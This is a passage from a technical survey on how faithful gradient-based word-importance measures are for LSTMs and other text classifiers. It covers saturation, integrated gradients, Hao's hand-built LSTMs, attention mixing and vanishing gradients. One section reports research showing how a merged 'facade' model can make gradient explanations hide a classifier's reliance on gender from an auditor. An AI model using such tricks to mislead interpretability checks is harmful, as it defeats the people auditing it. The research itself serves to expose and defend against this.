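for some point $\xi$ between 0 and $x$. The left side is the removal effect, and the first term on the right is gradient-times-input. The last term is the error, which grows with the curvature and with the square of the step. That leaves an empirical question: how much do trained networks bend over the length of a word's embedding, and do they bend more for some words than for others?

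### Two functions of one variable

Suppose a single number $x$ stands for a word, with 1 for present and 0 for removed, and let the output be $\tanh(3x)$. The tanh function, which LSTMs use throughout, is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Removing the word lowers the output from 0.995 to 0. But the slope at $x = 1$, where the curve has nearly levelled off, is only $3(1 - \tanh^2 3) = 0.03$. Gradient-times-input therefore understates the word's effect more than thirtyfold.

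A curve that returns to its starting value causes the opposite error. Let the output be $x^2 - x$, which is 0 at both $x = 1$ and $x = 0$. Removing the word leaves the output unchanged, but the slope at $x = 1$ is $2 - 1 = 1$, so gradient-times-input gives the word a score of 1.

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the end of the path with the average slope along it, which corrects both errors:

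$$\int_0^1 3\,(1 - \tanh^2 3\alpha)\, d\alpha = \tanh 3 - \tanh 0 = 0.995, \qquad \int_0^1 (2\alpha - 1)\, d\alpha = 0$$

The average slope of the first function includes the steep part near zero. The slope of the second runs from −1 to 1, so its negative and positive halves cancel in the average.

A slope can also vanish. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is a common network component that turns negative numbers into zero. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, even though the output depends only on $x$. Gradients in deep networks can also change very rapidly from point to point, a problem that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls gradient shattering and treats as worse than saturation.

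Small slopes don't necessarily spoil a ranking. Take two words with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and the output $\tanh(3x_1 + 0.5x_2)$. Gradient-times-input gives the first word a score of 0.011, far below its removal effect of 0.536, and the second a score of 0.002, against a removal effect of 0.003. It still ranks them correctly because both words pass through the same flat tanh, which shrinks both slopes by the same factor. If the output is instead $\tanh(3x_1) + 0.5x_2$, only the first word passes through the flat part. Its score is 0.03 and the second word's is 0.5, although removing the first word has about twice the effect of removing the second. Recursive ROAR and the planted-shortcut tests use only the ranking of the words, so a saturated function at the end of a network can't explain poor results on them. Saturation can explain those results only if some words pass through flatter parts of the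 network than others.

### What integrated gradients still assumes

Integrated gradients always equals the effect of moving to the baseline when there is only one variable, but with several words, a word's score can differ from the effect of moving that word alone, and it also depends on the chosen path. The straight path can run through long flat regions. *IG2* (2024) proposes a path that follows the gradient to avoid them, and *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) proposes concentrating on the part of the path where the output changes.

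The choice of baseline also affects the score, even with one variable. If "no information" were $x = 0.5$ instead of 0, the word in the tanh example would score 0.09 instead of 0.995, and the word in the other example would score 0.25 instead of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues defend zero vectors as the baseline for text, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, though they acknowledge that a zero vector isn't a valid input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that models trained to predict the next word never learned to treat a zero embedding as an absence of information.

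Software also has to approximate the integral with a finite number of steps. With a single step, taken at the real input, integrated gradients is just gradient-times-input. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that researchers who study the inner workings of networks rediscovered this measure and named it attribution patching. In the tanh example, ten equal steps give 0.85 and fifty give 0.97. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 steps for an LSTM translation system, more than they usually needed, because the network was so nonlinear.

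### LSTMs with weights set by hand

A heat map for a trained network is hard to judge without knowing what the network uses. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by setting the weights of four LSTMs by hand, so that each follows a known strategy and perfectly solves its task on strings of symbols. Hao compared gradient-times-input, integrated gradients from a zero baseline, removal by zeroing, a plain gradient, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer.

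The counting task is to determine whether a string contains more a's than b's. The network has one unit, which adds a fixed amount $v$ to its cell state for each a and subtracts $v$ for each b, with every gate held open. The score for "yes" is the tanh of the total. The letters should therefore get importance scores of about the same size, positive for a and negative for b, and both gradient-times-input and integrated gradients produced this pattern.

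The plain gradient gave every letter a score of zero because Hao added up the slopes for all the entries in a letter's vector, and in this network the slopes for a and b cancel. The gradient norm would give every letter the same positive score, since slopes can't cancel in a norm. These scores are right except for the missing sign.

The **subsequence task** is to decide whether a string of the letters a, b, c and d contains an a before a b, a b before a c, a c before a d, or a d before a c, at any distance. "acb" qualifies because the a comes before the b. Hao's first network for this task has seven counters. Four count the letters seen so far, and three count the b's, c's and d's that complete one of the pairs. After "aaabbc", the letter counters are at 3, 2, 1 and 0 and the pair counters at 2, 1 and 0, in units of $v$. A b adds to its pair counter only if an input gate is open, and that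 gate opens only after an a.

Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients mostly highlighted the right letters in this network, so Hao made it more saturated by raising $u$. Each letter adds $v = \tanh(u)$ to a counter, and tanh flattens as $u$ grows. The test string was "accb", in which the a and the b form the pair. As $u$ rose from 0.6 to 64, the a lost importance relative to the b. At $u = 8$, where $v$ rounds to 1.000, gradient-times-input gave scores of zero. Integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores at $u = 64$.

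Hao's published weights show how suddenly this can happen. The a affects the output only by opening the gate for the b. With $u = 0.7$, the gate is 98.2% open, and gradient-times-input is 0.24 for the a and 0.31 for the b. With $u = 0.8$, the network uses the same strategy and almost the same weights, but the gate is 99.97% open. Gradient-times-input is then only 0.004 for the a, but still 0.30 for the b. Yet without the a, the network's score for "yes" would drop from 0.58 to zero.

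In the **bracket task**, the network reads an unfinished string of round and square brackets and predicts which closing bracket must come next. After "[([]" the answer is ")", because the round bracket is the last one still open. The network keeps a stack of open brackets and holds the top one in a unit that is −1, 0 or 1. Hao multiplied this unit's input by a large constant, so the unit jumps between these values and has practically no slope except at the jumps. A correct explanation would give the last open bracket the highest score, but all three gradient-based methods gave every bracket a score of zero.

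Zero can't be the true value of the integral for integrated gradients, because completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in the output, and the output for the correct bracket changes from 0 to about 0.76. The scores are most likely zero because the output makes its whole jump between two of the points where the software samples the gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up and using more steps if they don't. That check would have exposed the error here, but it can't help with gradient-times-input, whose scores don't have to add up to the change in the output and really are zero for this network.

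### One task, two algorithms

Hao's second network for the subsequence task instead simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine that stores only its current state, one of a few, and updates it with each letter. At every step, the forget gate clears the cell state, and the network stores the automaton's new state and the latest letter there.

Hao compared the two networks on 100 random strings that contained at least one of the pairs. The test deletes the letter with the highest score, recomputes the scores, and repeats this until no pair remains. A good measure should need few deletions. Each deletion leaves an ordinary string, so the test avoids the unnatural inputs that masking produces in sentences. The figures are the average percentage of the string deleted.

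| Method | Network with counters | Network with automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Plain gradient (summed) | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Gradient-times-input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated gradients was close to the best possible result for one network and close to random for the other, although both solve the same task perfectly. Gradient-times-input also fell to the level of chance. For the automaton, it gave a nonzero score only to the last letter, because earlier letters influence the output through gates that Hao had fully saturated. (Recurrent layers can also lose gradients gradually over long texts, but these strings didn't need to be long for the scores to vanish.)

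Integrated gradients gave erratic scores for the automaton, with no pattern that Hao could identify. The method's path goes through inputs such as 40% of an a followed by 40% of a b, and the automaton's design doesn't determine a sensible state for those. A zero vector resets this network to its starting state, so zeroing a letter also erases the effect of every letter before it. Removal by zeroing therefore shows whether the label would change if only the rest of the string remained, rather than whether the letter itself mattered. It still got the best score in that column.

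These results are consistent with implementation invariance, a guarantee of integrated gradients that *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states as a requirement that the scores depend only on the mapping from inputs to outputs. The guarantee applies only to networks with equal outputs for all possible inputs, including the fractional letters along the path. These two networks only give the same labels to actual strings, and even on those strings their numerical outputs differ.

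In a closer case from Hao, the counter networks with $u = 8$, 16 and 64 have values of $v$ that differ by less than 0.001, yet integrated gradients gave them visibly different heat maps. This doesn't violate the guarantee either, because the three functions aren't exactly equal, but Hao concludes that the intuition behind the guarantee fails in practice.

The published weights suggest a numerical cause instead. This network uses a letter's vector only after multiplying it by $u$, so raising $u$ makes the same rise happen over a shorter distance near the baseline and hardly changes the integral. The exact scores for "accb" are about 0.5 for the a and 0.26 for the b at all three settings. With 50 equal steps and $u = 64$, however, the computation gives about 0 for the a and 0.19 for the b, because the first sample lies beyond the point where the gate opens. The variation therefore probably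 came from the quality of the approximation.

The value of implementation invariance is also debatable. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that explanations shouldn't depend on which of several equivalent sets of weights training produced. But if two networks compute identical outputs by different algorithms, faithful explanations of them might need to differ, and integrated gradients can't distinguish the two networks.

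### How flat trained networks are

The slope of a gate is its value times one minus its value, so a gate at 0.5 has a slope of 0.25 and a gate at 0.95 still has a slope of about 0.05. Hao's networks are far more extreme, where a typical gate has an input of 50 and therefore a slope of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. How much Hao's results matter for real models depends on the gate values that training produces.

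The evidence is mixed on whether the gates in trained LSTMs mostly take values near 0 or 1. Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020), in *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*, trained one-layer LSTMs to predict the next word in newspaper text. Most values of the forget gate ended up near 0 or 1, and most of the amounts added to the cell state were near −1, 0 or 1. Rounding these amounts seemed to lose little, since the rounded vectors grouped similar words together about as well as the originals. But Li, He and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training*, found that most values of the input and forget gates in a German–English translation model were around 0.5. They had to change the training method to push the gates towards 0 and 1, which didn't hurt performance. Neither team studied a text classifier.

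Hao's counting strategy is more realistic than the extreme weights. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) found that LSTMs trained to recognise a run of a's followed by the same number of b's learned to count in their cell state, though slightly imprecisely. The cell state of one LSTM showed it counting through 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's, but it still got the answer wrong. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) adds that the fully saturated version of an architecture often predicts which artificial languages a trained network can learn. Hao's networks are therefore a reasonable guide to the kinds of computation LSTMs perform, but their gradients are probably exactly zero more often than those of trained LSTMs.

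Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) provide more direct evidence in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*. They gave a trained LSTM that predicts the next word ten words from each of 20 passages, and measured its output as they scaled the embeddings of those words from zero to their real values. The probability of the next word varied in the middle of this path and was flat by the end. In one example, the network gave "than" a probability of 0.53 after "the shareholders claimed more". The gradient score for "more" was −0.0009, while integrated gradients gave it 0.66. A probability of 0.53 is far from the range where a softmax flattens, so the flatness must have come from further inside the network.

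They found the same thing in an image classifier, even before the softmax. They suggest that an important feature's gradient becomes small during training only once the network has learned the feature well, when the input is far from the decision boundary. If so, the features a model has learned best could have the smallest gradients, and a developer couldn't assume that a more accurate model has more informative gradients.

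Flat stretches can also distort integrated gradients. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) split the path for three image classifiers at the point where the logit had made 90% of its rise. For one of them, Inception-v3, this point came on average 28% of the way along. The vector of scores from the remaining stretch was about 2.5 times as long as the vector from the first. These later scores were large but had opposite signs, so they nearly cancelled when added. They were also noisier and did worse when Miglani and colleagues tested the ranking by deleting pixels. Using only the first part of the path improved the result for all three networks.

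This shows that an output can be flat when all the inputs grow together and still be sensitive to changes in individual inputs. A saturated output therefore doesn't always have a small gradient norm, since the norm also covers directions other than the path. Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so a completeness check can't detect errors that cancel.

Madsen and colleagues' results give a rough check on how much of the variation in text classification comes from saturation and curvature. If these were the main problem with gradient-times-input, integrated gradients should be more faithful in most cases. It was more faithful on film reviews for both the LSTM and RoBERTa, but less faithful for both models on the diabetes records and all three bAbI tasks. Too few steps or a poor baseline could explain some of the worse results, but correcting for curvature clearly isn't enough to make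 a measure faithful.

### Changing the gradients without changing the predictions

A model's gradients can change greatly while its predictions barely change. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to an output changes it by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by as much as 10. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) deliberately produced a similar effect in real text models in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*.

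They trained a small transformer, which they call a facade, to treat all classes as equally likely while having very large gradients at a chosen place. This was either the first word of the text or its stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"). Then they added the facade's outputs to those of a BERT classifier. They could also interleave the two models' weights to make the result look like one larger BERT. The merged model made the same prediction as the original on 99% of film-review sentences and 98% of SNLI examples.

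Merging the models changed the gradients almost completely. For BERT, the first word had the largest gradient-times-input by magnitude in 8.3% of film-review sentences with the original model and 99.5% with the merged model. For an LSTM, the share rose from 2.1% to 81.2%. SmoothGrad barely helped, as the share for the merged BERT model was still 98.3%.

Integrated gradients was much harder to manipulate. For BERT, the share went from 2.2% to 2.8%, and for the LSTM it fell from 6.1% to 3.8%. This fits the example with the sine wave, whose slopes largely cancel over a long path. But Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the original BERT classifier to have small gradients before merging it with the facade, and integrated gradients then ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of film-review sentences, though in only 5.6% of SNLI examples. The merged model's accuracy on film reviews was 92.4%, compared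 with 92.7% for the original.

They also showed how a developer could use this to deceive an auditor. They trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, using data with few female surgeons and few male physicians so that the model would rely on gender. In the original model, gradient-times-input gave gendered pronouns 15% more importance than the average token. After they merged the model with a facade that targets stop words, it gave them 56% less, even though the model's predictions had hardly changed. Integrated gradients still gave them 54% more.

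Gradient-times-input can therefore work on one classifier and fail on another with the same accuracy and nearly all the same predictions. This was a deliberate attack, though, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such misleading gradients. Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that are as different as possible.

### Training shapes slopes too

Training can also change what gradients highlight, even when the architecture stays the same. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) compared image classifiers trained in the standard way with classifiers of the same design that had adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to fool the network. Adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to small changes in the input, so it directly affects the slopes.

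Researchers ranked the pixels of each image by the size of the gradient, then trained one new network on only the top-ranked pixels and another on only the bottom-ranked ones. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the first network should be more accurate. For standard ResNets (a common type of deep image network) on two sets of photographs, the first network was less accurate whenever the networks saw fewer than 40% of the pixels. For ResNets with adversarial training, it was more accurate. Results also varied by task for a simpler standard network, whose gradient ranking passed the test on house numbers but did no better than a random ranking on pictures of clothing.

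Like ROAR, this test measures what new networks can learn from the pixels rather than what the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew which part of each image determined the label. Each image has two blocks, one with a handwritten 0 or 1 that determines the label and one with a fixed pattern unrelated to it. The digit appears at random in the top or bottom block. Standard networks classified 99.99% of the images correctly, and blanking out the uninformative block almost never changed their predictions, yet their gradients highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always in the top block, their gradients highlighted only the digit.

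Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage for cases where the gradient for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. They prove that it can occur in a simplified setting, for a very wide network with one hidden layer. In an example with ten input numbers, one of the first five is 1 or −1 and gives the label, and the other nine are zero. The gradient has the same size at each of the first five positions and is zero at the last five. When networks of the same design were trained adversarially, their gradients mostly highlighted the one position that gave the label.

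The leaked gradient correctly measures sensitivity, since a 1 at any of those five positions would change the output. But it doesn't measure what the network used for this input. Multiplying the gradient by the input would fix this in the example with ten numbers, because the other four candidates are zero, but not in text, where every word has a nonzero embedding.

The gradient norm doesn't always leak to a damaging degree in text classifiers, even though evidence in text also changes position. In Bastings and colleagues' test, the shortcut tokens stood at random positions, and BERT's gradient norm still identified them almost every time.

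## Recurrent layers: mixed inputs and fading gradients

LSTMs process words one after another, and researchers have blamed two effects of this for misleading heat maps. The first is mixing. The hidden state at each position (the running state that the network passes from word to word) contains information about other words, so a score for that state may not belong to the word at that position. This is mainly a problem for attention weights. The second is fading. A gradient can shrink as it passes back through many steps, so early words may get low gradient scores however much they mattered.

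### Mixed hidden states

When an LSTM processes "not good", its hidden state at "good" depends on both words. An attention layer on top of the LSTM computes weights for hidden states, not for words. A heat map that shows the weight of this hidden state over "good" therefore attributes to "good" importance that may come from "not".

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how similar the hidden states within a text are. They used **conicity**, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of them all:

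$$\text{conicity}(h_1, \dots, h_m) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos\big(h_i, \bar h\big), \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j$$

A conicity of 1 means that all the hidden states point in the same direction. For ordinary LSTMs with attention, conicity ranged from 0.43 on bAbI-3 to 0.77 on tweets and newsgroup posts. The conicity expected by chance is higher for shorter texts, because $m$ perpendicular vectors of equal length have a conicity of $1/\sqrt{m}$. Vectors with random directions had a conicity of 0.25 on SST and 0.02 on the diabetes records, so the LSTM's 0.61 on diabetes is further from chance than its 0.68 on SST.

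If the hidden states are nearly identical, the attention weights hardly matter, because the classifier receives a weighted average of the states, which is about the same whatever the weights are. Mohankumar and colleagues randomly shuffled the trained weights among the positions, and on several datasets the output hardly changed. They also erased hidden states in order of attention weight, and often had to erase a large fraction before the prediction flipped. In question answering, however, the weights concentrated on the answer words, and erasing those states flipped the prediction quickly.

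They then trained LSTMs to have less similar hidden states. One version, the Diversity LSTM, adds a penalty for conicity to the training objective. Another removes the part of each hidden state that points along the mean of the earlier ones. The penalty lowered conicity to between 0.04 and 0.24, and accuracy usually changed by less than three points. Shuffling the attention weights now changed the output a lot. The share of attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews fell from 28.6% to 3.1%, although punctuation makes up 11% of the tokens. On IMDB, the share of attention on a short extract that was enough for the prediction rose from 47% to 76%.

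However, conicity measures mixing only indirectly. Adding the same constant vector to every hidden state would raise conicity without moving any information between words.

### Keeping the word in its hidden state

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, measured the loss of word information more directly by estimating the mutual information between embeddings and hidden states, which is how much a hidden state reveals about the word at its position. They argue that training for classification does not reward a network for preserving this information, and they tried several ways to preserve it. One method appends the embedding to the hidden state, and a close variant adds the two together. Another, called tying, penalises the distance between them. A third trains the network to predict masked words as well as to classify.

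The table gives the drop in F1 score, in points, when they shuffled the attention weights of bidirectional LSTMs.

| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Embedding appended | Tying | Masked-word training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 5.0 | 4.7 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| AG News | 3.9 | 2.6 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| IMDB | 13.4 | 14.0 | 43.3 | 26.5 |
| Newsgroups | 14.1 | 28.2 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
| Anaemia | 22.4 | 22.2 | 27.6 | 37.7 |

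Appending the embedding guarantees that the word's information is available, but shuffling did much more damage than before on only one of the five datasets, the newsgroups. Adding the embedding gave similar results, even though it raised mutual information on SST from 2.3 to 5.1, slightly more than tying did. For attention weights to matter, therefore, a word's hidden state has to keep the word's own information and also contain less information about the other words.

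Another of their measurements supports this. In these networks, the final logit is the attention-weighted average of the logits that the classifier would produce from each hidden state alone. In an example from SST, most positions, even those with neutral words, gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. On AG News, the average probability from a single position was 0.89 in the ordinary LSTM and 0.62 with tying. If almost every position leads to the same prediction, it makes little difference which one gets the most attention.

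Extra layers seem to make the problem worse. When Tutek and Šnajder stacked three recurrent layers, shuffling lowered the ordinary model's score by only 0.7 points on SST and 1.4 on IMDB, and not at all on the newsgroups. They describe these experiments as preliminary.

None of these results proves that the original attention weights were unfaithful. Shuffling shows that other weights would have led to the same prediction, but the largest original weights may still have fallen on important words. Conicity was also almost equal on SST and IMDB (0.68 and 0.69), yet Madsen and colleagues found that their LSTM's attention weights were among the best importance measures on IMDB but not on SST.

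### Why mixing does not rule out input gradients

Suppose each word is a single number, and a recurrent network computes $h_1 = x_1$ and then $h_2 = 0.9\,h_1 + x_2$. The attention layer puts all its weight on $h_2$, so the output is $0.9\,x_1 + x_2$. The attention weights are 0 and 1, which suggests that the first word had no effect. The gradient at the input is 0.9 for the first word and 1 for the second, which correctly matches how much each word affects the output.

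The gradient is right because the chain rule follows every route from a word to the output, including the routes through hidden states at other positions:

$$\nabla_{x_i} f = \sum_{j} \left(\frac{d h_j}{d x_i}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j}$$

The sum includes every position $j$ whose hidden state depends on word $i$, so mixing alone does not invalidate the gradient norm, gradient-times-input or integrated gradients, which all use gradients at the embeddings. Mixing would be a problem for a gradient taken at the hidden states, which in the example is zero for the first position. Input gradients can still misstate a word's importance when words interact nonlinearly, but this error comes from curvature and can occur without recurrence.

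If mixing separates attention from the words, reducing the mixing should bring attention weights closer to input gradients. It mostly did in Mohankumar and colleagues' experiments. With the Diversity LSTM, the correlation between the two rose from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp and from 0.16 to 0.70 on bAbI-2, though it fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI. The Diversity LSTM's penalty changed the whole network, including the gradients, so the higher correlation doesn't show that the gradients were right before.

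### How a gradient fades in an LSTM

At each step, an LSTM updates its cell state $c_t$ and its hidden state $h_t$ as follows:

$$c_t = \phi_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\phi_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are the forget, input and output gates, $\tilde c_t$ is the new content, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. If the classifier reads only the last hidden state $h_T$, the gradient for an earlier word has to pass back through every step in between. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, write it as a product:

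$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_T}\left(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}}\right)\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

Only the product in the middle depends on how far back the word is. Each of its factors has several terms that contain a weight matrix. Ismail and colleagues assume that these terms approach zero over many steps, as they do when the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1. This leaves $o_k \odot (1 - \tanh^2 c_k) \odot \phi_k$ for each step. Each part is at most 1, so the gradient shrinks with distance, an effect they call **vanishing saliency**.

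Their simplified formula overstates the effect, though. It applies the output gate and the slope of the tanh at every step, but the cell state passes straight to the next cell state without going through either. On that route they apply only once, at the end:

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial c_t} \approx o_T \odot (1 - \tanh^2 c_T) \odot \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} \phi_k$$

How fast the gradient fades along this route therefore depends on the forget-gate values that a particular network learned, not just on its being an LSTM. With a forget gate of 0.9 at every step, 12% of the gradient remains after 20 words, about the length of a sentence in SST, and less than a hundred-millionth remains after 180 words, the length of a typical IMDB review. With a forget gate of 0.99, 82% remains after 20 words and 16% after 180. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) stresses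 that the LSTM's memory cell exists to prevent this fading, and that a forget gate at or near 1 passes errors back without scaling them.

Even a gradient that fades may be faithful. Applying the update rule repeatedly from an empty cell state gives

$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}\phi_k\right) \odot i_t \odot \tilde c_t$$

The same product of forget-gate values shrinks both a word's contribution to the final state and its gradient. If little of the first word's contribution remains in the final state, a low score for that word is correct. Showing that fading makes gradients unfaithful requires a network whose output demonstrably depends on early words despite their low gradients.

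### The box experiments

Ismail and colleagues tried to build such a case with artificial data. Each example has 100 time steps with 100 numbers per step, all random noise except for a box covering some of the features over a stretch of time. They add 1 to every number in the box for one class and subtract 1 for the other. The box covers roughly the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30. The network has to tell the classes apart, and the importance score is the absolute value of the gradient.

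They compared an ordinary LSTM with several variants, including one with their own addition, **input-cell attention**, which replaces each step's input with a weighted mix of all the inputs so far. This gives the gradient a short route from the last step to every earlier one. The table shows each network's accuracy in per cent and the overlap between its scores and the input (maximum 1).

| Network | Early box | Middle box | Late box |
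|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4 / 0.000 | 98.6 / 0.000 | 100.0 / 0.019 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 50.7 / 0.000 | 53.2 / 0.000 | 100.0 / 0.013 |
| LSTM with max pooling | 99.9 / 0.002 | 100.0 / 0.001 | 100.0 / 0.002 |
| LSTM with attention on top | 100.0 / 0.048 | 100.0 / 0.048 | 100.0 / 0.045 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100.0 / 0.103 | 100.0 / 0.124 | 100.0 / 0.110 |

The early-box result looks like a plain failure of the gradient, but the LSTM classified only 53.4% of examples correctly, hardly better than guessing. It had not learned to use the box, so low scores for the box may be perfectly faithful. The same applies to the bidirectional LSTM on both the early and the middle box. (Its backward chain should have no trouble with an early box, so the classifier probably read only the last position, where that chain has seen just one step.)

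The middle box is much better evidence. The LSTM was 98.6% accurate, and nothing outside the box distinguishes the classes, so it must have used the box. Yet the overlap was 0.000. In an example heat map from this dataset, the scores are high only in the last few steps, which contain only noise.

However, the overlap score compares the gradients with the absolute values of the input, including noise, rather than with a map of the box, so even a map with 1 inside the box and 0 elsewhere would not score perfectly. Gradients that are small everywhere also score close to zero, even if they rank the box highest. Low scores therefore need not come from fading. Max pooling takes the largest value of each hidden unit over all steps, which gives the gradient a short route to any step it selects. Yet the overlap for the network with max pooling never exceeded 0.002, even though the network was at least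 99.9% accurate wherever the box was.

The gradients could also be correct as measures of sensitivity. Hundreds of numbers shifted in the same direction can together decide the label even if each has a small effect, while larger effects from recent noise partly cancel. A heat map of absolute gradients would then highlight the noise. Multiplying the gradients by the input might help, but the experiment doesn't test this because Ismail and colleagues used the plain gradient to represent all gradient-based methods.

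Their test on brain scans does not rely on the overlap score. The networks had to identify which task a person was performing from a recording that ended with a rest period. Networks trained on the rest periods alone did no better than chance. Yet of the tenth of features that scored highest for the ordinary LSTM, more than 70% came from the rest period. Removing this top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the features that scored highest for the network with input-cell attention lowered it by 6%. The ordinary LSTM therefore depended more on the other network's top features than on its own top features, which is hard to reconcile with faithful gradients.

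Adding input-cell attention to an LSTM produces a different network that may use different evidence, so it doesn't repair the explanation of the original LSTM. The new network can also be less accurate. When the box moved from example to example, it reached only 77.6% accuracy, while an LSTM with ordinary attention on top reached 100%.

### GRU, LSTM and bidirectional GRU

*On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compared importance measures on three recurrent networks for text: an LSTM, a GRU and a bidirectional GRU (BiGRU). A GRU has two gates instead of the LSTM's three and no separate cell state. The BiGRU joins the final state of a forward chain to the final state of a backward one.

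They took 142 film-review sentences with two parts joined by "but", such as "The fight scenes are fun but it grows tedious". For each method, they added up the word scores in each part, deleted the part with the higher total and recorded how much the predicted class's probability fell. A bigger fall means a more faithful method. They also tested their own method, REAT, which scores a word by multiplying the change it makes to the hidden state by the share of that change that remains after later forgetting.

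| Method | GRU | LSTM | BiGRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.272 | 0.243 | 0.068 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.301 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.113 |
| LIME | 0.209 | 0.188 | 0.092 |
| REAT without forgetting | 0.213 | 0.207 | 0.114 |
| REAT | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.196 |

Gradient-times-input scored higher than the gradient norm on the GRU and the BiGRU but lower on the LSTM. The smaller differences could be noise, since there were 142 sentences and only two parts to choose between. The BiGRU result is less likely to be noise because gradient-times-input scored more than twice as high as the norm.

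Fading might explain why the norm did worse on the BiGRU. All the methods scored lower there than on the GRU, but the norm lost the most, falling from 87% of REAT's score on the GRU to 35% on the BiGRU. In a sentence with "but", the second part usually decides the verdict. A gradient that fades with distance favours that part in a network that reads from left to right, so the norm could pick the correct part just because it comes last. The backward chain of a BiGRU finishes at the first word, which removes this advantage. Confirming this explanation would require checking which part each method chose. If it is correct, fading can make a method look more faithful than it is.

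The results for REAT also support the view that a faithful importance measure should reflect forgetting. REAT's forgetting term contains the same kind of product that Ismail and colleagues consider the source of the problem, and removing the term lowered REAT's score on all three networks.

A separate test by Du and colleagues shows that a more plausible measure can be less faithful. They checked how often positive adjectives scored higher than negative ones as evidence for a positive label. On the LSTM, this held in 80.8% of the SST sentences for gradient-times-input and 42.3% for the gradient norm, although the norm had been more faithful. The norm was at a disadvantage because it has no sign.

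### Does either claim explain the LSTM results?

On film reviews, Madsen and colleagues found gradient-times-input more faithful than the gradient norm for LSTMs, and Bastings and colleagues mostly did too. Neither mixing nor fading explains this directly, because both measures use the same gradient:

$$\text{GxI}_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f \rVert \, \lVert x_i \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle between the gradient and the embedding. Anything that shrinks a word's gradient shrinks both scores by the same factor, so the rankings can differ only because of the embedding's length, the angle or the sign.

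Fading gradients could still reduce the norm's faithfulness more than that of gradient-times-input. Suppose the last words of a review are neutral but have large gradients because they are close to the output. The norm ranks them highest, but gradient-times-input can give them low scores if their embeddings are nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

Fading gradients are unlikely to be the main cause, given the architectures in these studies. Both teams' LSTMs had an attention layer on top, which gives the gradient a short route to every word. Fading should matter more in Atanasova and colleagues' LSTM, which had no such layer, so the norm should have done worse there. It did better, although the studies also differed in how they tested faithfulness.

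An arithmetic task suggests another explanation. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single hidden unit, to add two numbers at random positions in a sequence. Each step had two input slots, the first for the numbers to be added and the second for all other numbers. Gradient-times-input identified the two numbers almost perfectly and assigned almost no importance to the other steps. The plain gradient did so poorly that Arras and colleagues left out its results.

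A network that adds up the first slot has a slope of 1 for that slot at every step, whether or not the slot contains a number, so every step gets the same gradient norm. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives zero where the slot is empty and the number itself where it isn't. Gradient-times-input didn't favour the later number, so the gradient can't have faded much over these sequences of 13 or 14 steps.

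An LSTM that classifies sentiment by adding up evidence in its cell state would behave similarly. Its gradient would be roughly the same for every word, and the embeddings would contain most of the information about which words mattered. This would favour gradient-times-input even without mixing or fading. This explanation is a conjecture, and no study seems to have tested whether mixing, fading or additive behaviour caused the film-review results. Researchers could test this directly by planting shortcuts at set distances from the end of a text and comparing the two measures with and without an attention layer.

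### State-space models

Recurrence has returned in state-space models, which process long texts more cheaply than transformers. The best known is Mamba. Each layer updates a state with a linear rule:

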